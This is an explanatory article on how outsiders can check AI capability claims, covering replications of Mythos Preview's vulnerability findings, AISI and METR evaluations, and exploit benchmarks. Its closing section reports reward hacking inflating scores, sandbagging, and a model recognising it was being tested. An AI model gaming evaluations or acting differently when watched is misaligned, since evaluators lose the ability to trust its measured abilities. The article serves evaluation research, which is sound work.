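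The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculated that if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 2³⁰ choices, or a billion. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that relied on 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. However, the generator produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Candidate 876, for example, would also have worked for P-256, and nobody knows why the agency skipped it.

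### Forecasts and exam marks

The exotic sphere and the seeds are single successes. A record of forecasts can also support claims about rates and comparisons, because every forecast gets a score, including the bad ones. Anyone with the forecasts and a storm's recorded path can measure how far apart they were. Memorization cannot explain a good result, because nobody could have trained a model on a storm that had not yet formed.

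Google DeepMind's hurricane model has a record that anyone can check. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well as the center did. A 30% improvement would reduce a 200-mile error to 140 miles.

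The center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's model and rank it among their best tools. This makes the comparison more impressive, since they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. But part of one season is a small sample, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors. The 30% advantage is also the largest at any range, so it overstates the typical one.

Exam answers are harder to score because somebody has to judge them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. The Olympiad's official coordinators, who mark the students' work, also marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. The threshold for a gold medal was 35, so one lost point would have meant silver.

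A marker chosen by the company may be more willing to overlook a small gap in an argument, so the coordinators' marks were better evidence on the day of the announcement. OpenAI partly made up for this by publishing its answers, which let any mathematician look for mistakes. Readers can confirm that the proofs are right, but it is less certain whether each would have earned full marks under the official scheme.

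Readers cannot tell from the answers under what conditions the exam was taken. In a post on a forum for Lean users, Asher (2025) listed OpenAI's conditions, including no internet, no tools and about as much time as the students had, but said it was unclear how much computing was used. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said at the time that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. Official marking therefore did not make Google's claims on those points any easier to verify than OpenAI's.

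### Steering, failed attempts and novelty

The curve seeds would be the same whether Claude had worked alone or with a team of cryptographers, so checking them can't establish how much help it had. Valsorda credits the solution to ten named people at Anthropic, while Anthropic's title credits Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the joke-sentence theory. That suggests light steering, but leaving out this false lead may itself have helped, because Anthropic's staff had followed it in earlier attempts and found nothing.

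Similar results can involve very different amounts of human help. In 2026, Mythos Preview developed two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that Anthropic described as mostly autonomous. A researcher worked with the model on one of them. For the other, a researcher built the surrounding software, and the model then found the attack by itself. Readers could not have told from the finished attacks how the researchers' involvement differed.

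Even experts who check a result may see little of how the model reached it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI asked Timothy Gowers, Will Sawin and other mathematicians to verify the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outsiders saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. They could verify the proof, but had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model had found it.

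A correct result also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A company whose model solved two of 500 open problems could publish the same two proofs as one whose model solved two out of two. Valsorda's bounty fixed the question in advance, so Anthropic could not change it to suit its answer. But the bounty doesn't show whether Claude failed on other puzzles. A benchmark such as FrontierMath limits this selection by fixing the whole list of problems before the test.

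A result can also be correct without being new. Before the unit-distance proof, OpenAI had announced that a model had solved several other Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, showed that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can do original mathematics. Bloom later signed the paper that accompanied the unit-distance proof. Because he had publicly rejected the earlier claim, his signature is good evidence that this result was new.

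Unpublished work is harder to check for because a literature search won't find it. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. It said it began work on 1 September, a week before the announcement, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show where the idea came from.

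A dispute in biology that month raised the same problem. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

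Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026). If this is true, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by either of the two most obvious routes. The two groups may have found the same system independently, as scientists working on similar questions often do. But Anthropic's statement does not settle how much its own biologists guided the search, which is what Mestre questioned.

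The DNA sequences cannot settle the dispute because they would be the same on either account. Dated drafts and conversations from the Copenhagen team could show what the team knew and when. To show how much the agents did alone, Anthropic would have to release the record of the search, including who chose the target and what instructions people gave. The system's function was still unknown in early October, so the importance of the discovery was uncertain.

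## Independent replication

One correct proof or patch does not show whether the model succeeds every time or once in a thousand attempts. Finding out requires a new test, preferably run by people the developer did not choose.

In 2019 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined two terms that researchers had often used interchangeably. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data with the same methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. Reproducing a result can expose a mistake in the analysis, but only a replication can show that the original data were unusual.

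### How often published findings hold up

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on its attempt to replicate 100 published psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The New York Times (2026) gives the figure as 39%, the share the replicating teams judged successful. In 2018 another group repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them (62%) replicated.

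The newest large replication project, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and had funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The attempts succeeded for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers if each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 measures of success the paper compares. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) concludes from simulations based on SCORE that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a finding holds.

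Attempts to reproduce a result also often fail, though reproduction should be easier. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE teams precisely reproduced 54% of the 143 papers they tested, and 77% of those that had shared both data and code. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of recent articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. Most of the problems arose in data cleaning and selection, before the analysis.

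These percentages are not a good starting estimate for claims about AI models, because a software flaw either exists or does not, while a psychology experiment estimates an average from a sample of people. But SCORE tried to replicate only positive results, and results selected for being positive tend to shrink when replicated. A developer's showcase is also a selection of its best results, so those may shrink too. Since the success rate in SCORE depended so heavily on how success was measured, anyone who tries to replicate a capability claim should define success beforehand.

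### Repeating a test when few people have the model

Outsiders can rerun Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own tasks, give it new tasks, or try to reach its findings with other models.

A rerun is the nearest equivalent to reproduction. It requires the model, Anthropic's prompts, the surrounding software and the same version of the target. Few outsiders had Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and a successful run with its successor, Mythos 5.1, would not confirm a claim about the earlier model. A model's answers also vary between runs, so a rerun has to compare success rates over many attempts.

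Testing Mythos Preview on new tasks is closer to replication. The scan of curl was one such test, and government evaluators ran others. The results have varied with the task. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, reports that XBOW, a security company with early access, called the model a major advance at finding possible flaws, especially from source code. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW was less impressed by how the model validated exploits. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, the code-scanning company Semgrep tested many models on one type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a record. Mythos came 15th of 17 on the share of known flaws it found. The comparison was uneven, because Mythos ran inside a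 product set up to look for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

Reproducing a model's findings with other models tests whether only that model could have made them. If a cheap model also finds the FreeBSD flaw, that refutes the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found it, but it is not evidence against Mythos Preview's ability. It also doesn't show whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws for the same money.

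Anthropic wrote of a "leap" in skills that earlier models already had, and its own researchers had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 confirmed high-severity flaws by February, according to flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*. Anthropic had not claimed that other models could find nothing. Whether they can find similar flaws still matters, because the case for restricting access is weak if attackers can do much the same with models that anyone can use.

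### Other models on the showcase flaws

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published soon after the launch, describes giving the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small or cheap models, with some context about where its input came from. Each model answered a single question without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. At least one of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is not open-weight, meaning the public can't download its parameters, so critics of Anthropic were wrong to cite the result as eight of eight open-weight models.

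The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models worked it out in full, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers five of the showcase cases. Vidoc used an open-source coding tool to run Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on the relevant files. In every run, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in the other two programs.

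Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a very different result. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, and none of the 40 runs on either flaw gave a fully correct answer. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function.

Vidoc's and Semgrep's results differ most for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw. The model succeeded in all three of Vidoc's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight. If the two set-ups were equally effective, the chance that all three successes in the eleven runs would be Vidoc's is 1 in 165. The difference is more likely due to elicitation than to chance. Vidoc had the model divide the file into chunks and assigned a separate agent to each, while Semgrep asked about the whole file at once. Semgrep's failures therefore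 don't show that public models lack the ability.

Niels Provos, a security engineer, added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw himself in 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes a system in which one agent directs several specialised agents and keeps a written journal of the investigation. An early version using Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not prove it was real. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a running copy of OpenBSD. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus.

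In June, Cisco reported that it had scanned 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks and had tested its harness with six frontier models, including Mythos Preview. This work is often cited alongside these attempts, but Cisco did not try to find the showcase flaws again. According to flyingpenguin, the tests with six models showed that the results did not depend on Mythos. But Cisco, which was promoting the harness as a framework that works with any model, published no results for individual models. The harness could have worked with all six even if one model found nearly everything.

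### Putting the search back

The main objection to Fort's test is that he had already done the search for the models. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines of code. Vidoc's agents divided the faulty file, which has 1,653 lines, into 42 chunks. At that size, the whole kernel would fill about 190,000 chunks, and Fort gave the models the right one. In his prompt for the OpenBSD flaw, he also directed them to the arithmetic behind it.

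Fort acknowledged both limits and replied that any well-designed system narrows the code down before examining it closely, as Anthropic's did when it ranked files by how promising they looked. But Anthropic's model had to rank the files without knowing which ones contained the flaws. Vidoc had a better reply to the same objection. Its published prompt told an agent to focus on the faulty lines, but the model itself had chosen those line ranges when it divided up the file, though Vidoc's staff had chosen the file.

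A week after the launch, Fort published a test that answered more of the objection. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, prompts it for possible flaws, and then has it recheck its own findings over several rounds. Fort ran six models three times each on the complete FreeBSD file, and 13 of the 18 runs found the flaw. He then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model. Maintainers confirmed some of the bugs this scan found. Fort also reported a memory flaw that appeared to be about 26 years old, but its severity was still undecided. The scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees.

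The scanner treats each file separately, so the model would have been just as likely to notice the Mythos flaw in a scan of the whole kernel. But that scan left hundreds of findings, and AISLE looked closely at only the 30 to 40 top-ranked ones. Fort did not show that the Mythos flaw would have been among them, and he did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test of AISLE's scanner. clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on such tools, ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Neither run reported the Mythos flaw. The first model, Gemma, had imagined a safety check that the code did not contain. The second, gpt-oss-20b, had noticed the flaw but could not decide whether it was real.

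In clearbluejar's first run on the faulty file, Gemma missed the flaw, which on its own would have looked like a failed replication. Gemma then found the flaw in all 17 further runs, so it missed only once in 18. For gpt-oss-20b, the finding passed the scanner's checks in 11 of 14 repeats. Most of the other attempts used only three runs per model, and a model that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three.

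| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, April | The faulty function, with context | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 | $0.11 per million tokens for the cheapest model |
| Fort, a week later | The faulty file | Found in 13 of 18 runs | Not reported | Under $100, including two kernel scans |
| Vidoc Security | The faulty file, divided up by the model | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Found in 3 of 6 runs | Under $30 per file |
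| Semgrep | The faulty file | No full answer in 40 runs | No full answer in 40 runs | Not given |
| Provos | The old OpenBSD code | Not tried | Found, then proved with manual steering | $30 to $150 per run |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Missed at first, usually found in repeats on the faulty file | Not tried | About $12 |

Another objection is that the flaws were already public when anyone tried to find them again. The models in Fort's first test already existed at the launch, so they had probably not learned the answers from Anthropic's announcement. But the researchers knew the answers, so they could choose the target, adjust the prompt and recognise a correct answer among wrong ones. Mythos Preview's operators had no known answer to compare with.

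The FreeBSD flaw may also have been partly known much earlier. According to flyingpenguin, MIT fixed the same mistake in related code in 2007, and the fix was in Mythos Preview's training data. This does not prove that the model recalled it. But if the old fix helped Mythos Preview, it probably helped the other models too, which would make the flaw a poor test of whether any of them can find something new.

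Finding new flaws avoids this objection, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Provos reported that his system had found unknown flaws in four widely used open-source projects, including an 18-year-old mistake found by the open-weight model GLM 5.1. He withheld the projects' names while their maintainers worked on fixes, so his claim was as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's.

AISLE has better public evidence of new discoveries. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, the company reports that it found six of the ten curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication in late August, after scans by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had reported none. The result is good evidence for AISLE's system as a whole but weaker evidence for small models, because AISLE uses many models, which have included Anthropic's.

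### False alarms on sound code

A model that calls all code vulnerable will appear to find every flaw. After Fort published his first test, a reader, Chase Brower, showed one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran six models on both the faulty and corrected code, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code.

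The likelihood ratio of such an alarm is 1 divided by 12/18, or 1.5, the same as for the invented endorsement at the start. At a false-alarm rate of 12/18, models would raise about 127,000 false alarms across the kernel's 190,000 chunks. The true number would probably be lower, since a corrected function looks more like a faulty one than most code does. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes in either direction, but three clean runs on the corrected code are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

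Fort replied that the system around the model has to catch such errors, and his scanner did catch most of them. In the test on whole files, the models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the old code and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the corrected code, a likelihood ratio of 13. These counts exclude any false reports about the rest of the file.

clearbluejar counted those as well. Gemma's first run on the 50 files ended with 30 supposedly valid findings. clearbluejar read all of them and found one real defect, which was not the Mythos flaw. An added step, in which the model checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, reduced the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the Mythos flaw in five out of five trials, but clearbluejar had to feed that finding in separately because the first run had missed it. The post therefore does not show a single run that began with 50 files and ended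 with a short list containing the flaw.

Neither side has the figures for a fair comparison. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms Mythos Preview raises before any filtering. Partner companies have published false-positive rates for their whole process, and these rates differ widely. Palo Alto Networks had about 30% false positives using Mythos and two other models, according to Axios, and the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Cisco reported under 3%, but only after AI and human experts had validated each finding.

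### From a flaw to a working attack

None of these attempts matched Mythos Preview's most impressive results, which were working exploits. Fort asked his models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they described plausible approaches, which he did not test. None of the models thought of the method Mythos Preview had used to get round the main practical obstacle, though several suggested other methods. Fort accepted that Mythos Preview may be ahead in this kind of invention, but expected the gap to narrow if the other models had tools. Vidoc did not attempt an exploit.

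The closest match came from Calif.io, the security company that had used Opus 4.6, with human guidance, to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. According to flyingpenguin, this took about four hours. The result shows that an older model could contribute to a working attack, but not that it could produce one alone.

Safeguards make this part of the claim harder to replicate with public models. Provos asked a model to build an exploit for one of the new flaws he had found, so that he could judge the flaw's severity. The model refused to finish, which is not evidence that it lacked the ability.

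Standard tests provide a more direct comparison. ExploitBench gives models descriptions of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asks them to build exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of attack on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Outsiders can check only part of this comparison because, as Epoch AI notes, the full records of the other models' runs are public but those of Mythos Preview are missing from the collection.

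Fort argued that exploits matter less to defenders, who mostly need to find, sort and fix flaws. That is a reason to use cheaper models, but it does not answer Anthropic's claim, which was partly about attack. Provos disagreed with Fort even about defence, arguing that a working demonstration is the quickest way to eliminate false alarms. If he is right, a model that is better at exploiting flaws is also more useful for finding them, because people have fewer mistaken reports to read.

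The replicators had commercial interests too. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep all sell scanning systems, and all three concluded that the system around the model matters a lot. But much of their evidence is easier to check than Anthropic's. Fort published his transcripts and released his scanner, which let Brower and clearbluejar find the weaknesses in his results.

### The rise across 21 organisations

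Replicating a few showcase flaws cannot show whether Mythos Preview changed how many flaws people find overall. Epoch AI's count of high and critical CVE records for 21 organisations that had used the model through Project Glasswing is more direct evidence. Compared with a typical month of 2025, the group's count was 142% higher in April 2026 and 262% higher in May. At those rates, an organisation that had ten such records in a typical month of 2025 would have had about 24 in April and 36 in May.

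The timing fits Anthropic's claim, and the counts may understate the change. Vulnerabilities often take months to reach the public catalogue, and a single record can cover many bugs, as when Mozilla grouped the flaws its own staff had found.

Extra spending could also have produced much of the rise. Anthropic's free credits paid for part of the search, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added further investment. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of flaws found grows with the square root of the money spent, because the easy ones run out. Spending 13 times as much would then produce the May figure with no improvement in the model.

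Other models also contributed to the rise. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was using OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. Companies may also have searched harder because the launch alarmed them. Reports of vulnerabilities were already increasing before Mythos Preview and reached a record in 2025, so some of the growth since its launch would probably have happened anyway.

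Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had already been very good. It thought Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, although reviewers and maintainers have since lowered many of Claude's severity ratings. Epoch AI's analysis did not include a comparison group of similar organisations that had spent as much on public models over the same months, which would have helped to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effect of the spending.

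## Tests and reviews by outside evaluators

Most of the people who tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings did not have access to Mythos Preview, but AISI did. It has tested AI models' security skills since 2023, writing harder tasks as the models improved, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on tasks that Anthropic had not chosen.

### Simulated attacks at AISI

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. But according to a news report republished by HEAL Security, Mythos Preview was not significantly different from other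 recent models on individual tasks like these.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

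Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. The finished attacks alone are also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also uses the failed attempts. However, the steps within an attempt depend on one another, so they don't count as 32 separate tests.

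AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and directed it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, but AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the simulation.

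A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's post, which reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that simulation before. AISI's chart, reproduced by The Decoder, shows that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, also finished The Last Ones in its best attempt.

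Project Glasswing participants appear to have received the newer version, which Epoch AI found was much stronger than the early one. If so, the widely quoted April results understate the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

AISI's results are good evidence for Anthropic's claim that the model can carry out long attacks without help. They are much weaker evidence that it can find unknown flaws in software that experts have studied for years, because AISI built its networks to be vulnerable.

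The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In the autumn of 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and security. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own servers without the company's permission because anyone can download their parameters. The result favored American companies, whose business the Commerce Department promotes, so it would have been stronger evidence of an American lead if it had come from a neutral country.

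Evaluators seldom have that freedom with the leading American models. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, lists 15 evaluation reports on its website. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese family of downloadable models.

### METR's time horizon

METR also tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

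The 16 hours are a measure of how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks and measures or estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then fits a curve that relates this human time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In simplified form, the curve is:

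odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The odds of success are then 1 (a 50% chance) on a 16-hour task, 4 (80%) on a 4-hour task and 0.25 (20%) on a 64-hour task. So a model with a 16-hour horizon may still fail one in five tasks that take a person four hours.

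Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the estimates for the best models are uncertain partly because METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and often has to guess how long a person would take on the long ones. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview, so the published horizons barely separate the two models. A task-by-task comparison might separate them better, since both attempted similar tasks.

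METR said Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, so the model's true time horizon could be much longer than 16 hours.

Before Mythos Preview's release, METR also tested a version of it on an unpublished machine learning problem. According to the web page *METR*, which summarises the findings, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The work would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. The model also judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It probably did not answer from memory, because the problem was unpublished, but a difference of two insights on one problem is weak evidence about research ability in general.

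### Exploit benchmarks and who ran them

Two academic benchmarks give stronger evidence about exploitation than XBOW's mixed assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the benchmark results in a post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome. It gives the model the patch that fixed each flaw, so it does not test whether the model can find flaws. Software scores the attempt on 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. For the higher levels, the software repeats the attack under changed conditions, so an exploit that works in only one set-up fails.

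Each model had three attempts per flaw in a basic version of the test, and three more in a version that prompted it to keep going or to finish in time. Across both versions, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. That total includes every flaw on which it reached that level at least once in six attempts, so it overstates how often a single attempt works. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in six about 88% of the time. No other model reached the highest level under those conditions, although one did on two flaws with its own proprietary software.

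ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws from many open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Researchers at four universities and institutes led it, with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. The test ran with several standard defences switched off, so these rates would probably be lower against ordinary installations.

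Anthropic ran part of these tests itself, in addition to giving access. Its staff ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Anthropic staff also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials for ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues describe the work as a collaboration and write that Anthropic is supporting the development of such benchmarks.

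The outside researchers still chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules, which limited Anthropic's ability to make its model look better than it was. Lee and Brumley could confirm from the records that the submitted exploits were real. But those records cover only the submitted attempts, so they cannot show whether Anthropic left out others. If the outside researchers ran every trial themselves, readers would not have to rely on Anthropic to report every attempt.

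| Test | Who ran Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert exercises | AISI | 73% | Similar to other recent models |
| AISI, The Last Ones, April | AISI | Finished 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | Opus 4.6: 0 of 10; 16 steps |
| METR, time horizon | METR | At least 16 hours | Opus 4.6: about 12 hours |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 21 of 41 flaws | Other models: none under the same conditions |
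| ExploitGym | Anthropic | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 |

The model's lead is largest on the two tests that Anthropic ran. This may only be because the model improved most at exploitation, as Epoch AI also concluded, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat those tests.

### What can distort a score

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what kind of claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different set-ups. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest realistic tools and budget. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and give every model the same harness or set of harnesses. To show that safeguards hold, evaluators should attack the safeguards as hard as a real adversary would.

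ExploitBench's main results meet the standard for a comparison because every model used the same harness and the same limit of 300 turns. ExploitGym ran each model with the harness its developer recommends, which is a reasonable way to compare the products people use, but some of the difference in results may come from the harness.

A model can score too high through reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the records and disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. Similarly, in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview obtained the secret text in 226 tasks but used a flaw other than the intended one in 69 of them. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is about ten times if only successes using the intended flaw count, and about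 six times if all successes do. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the right count depends on whether the claim is about exploiting a given flaw or about breaking in.

Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training or finds them online during the test, is a real risk for both exploit benchmarks because they use old flaws with public patches. For one flaw, though, Mythos Preview used a method that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public description of it, so the model probably did not copy it. Anthropic also ran a test on 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that manage digital money, all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited every one in simulation and took about 75% more money than the next best model. This test avoids the most obvious kind of contamination, but it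 is small and Anthropic helped design it.

Other problems make scores too low. A model may refuse a task because of its safeguards, or fail because the task is broken, for example if a necessary file is missing. It may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The evaluation company Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to it that high scores could lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the skill. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its written reasoning showed that it suspected its behaviour was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it.

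If a developer claims that its model *can* break into a network, a refusal or a broken task only makes the claim harder to prove. If it claims that the model *cannot* do something dangerous, the same problems could make a false claim look true. Reward hacking and contamination mainly threaten claims that a model can do something.

In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI gave the budget, the number of attempts and the main differences between the test environment and real networks. It did not describe any checks for shortcuts, refusals or sandbagging. Those checks could matter even for a 32-step attack, since a model might reach the end by an unintended route.

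OpenAI's playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. In the April test, 10 attempts of at most 100 million tokens each produced 3 complete takeovers, an average of at most about 333 million tokens per takeover, including the failed attempts. An attacker who can try again will care more about that figure than about the 30% success rate, which may sound reassuring to a defender.

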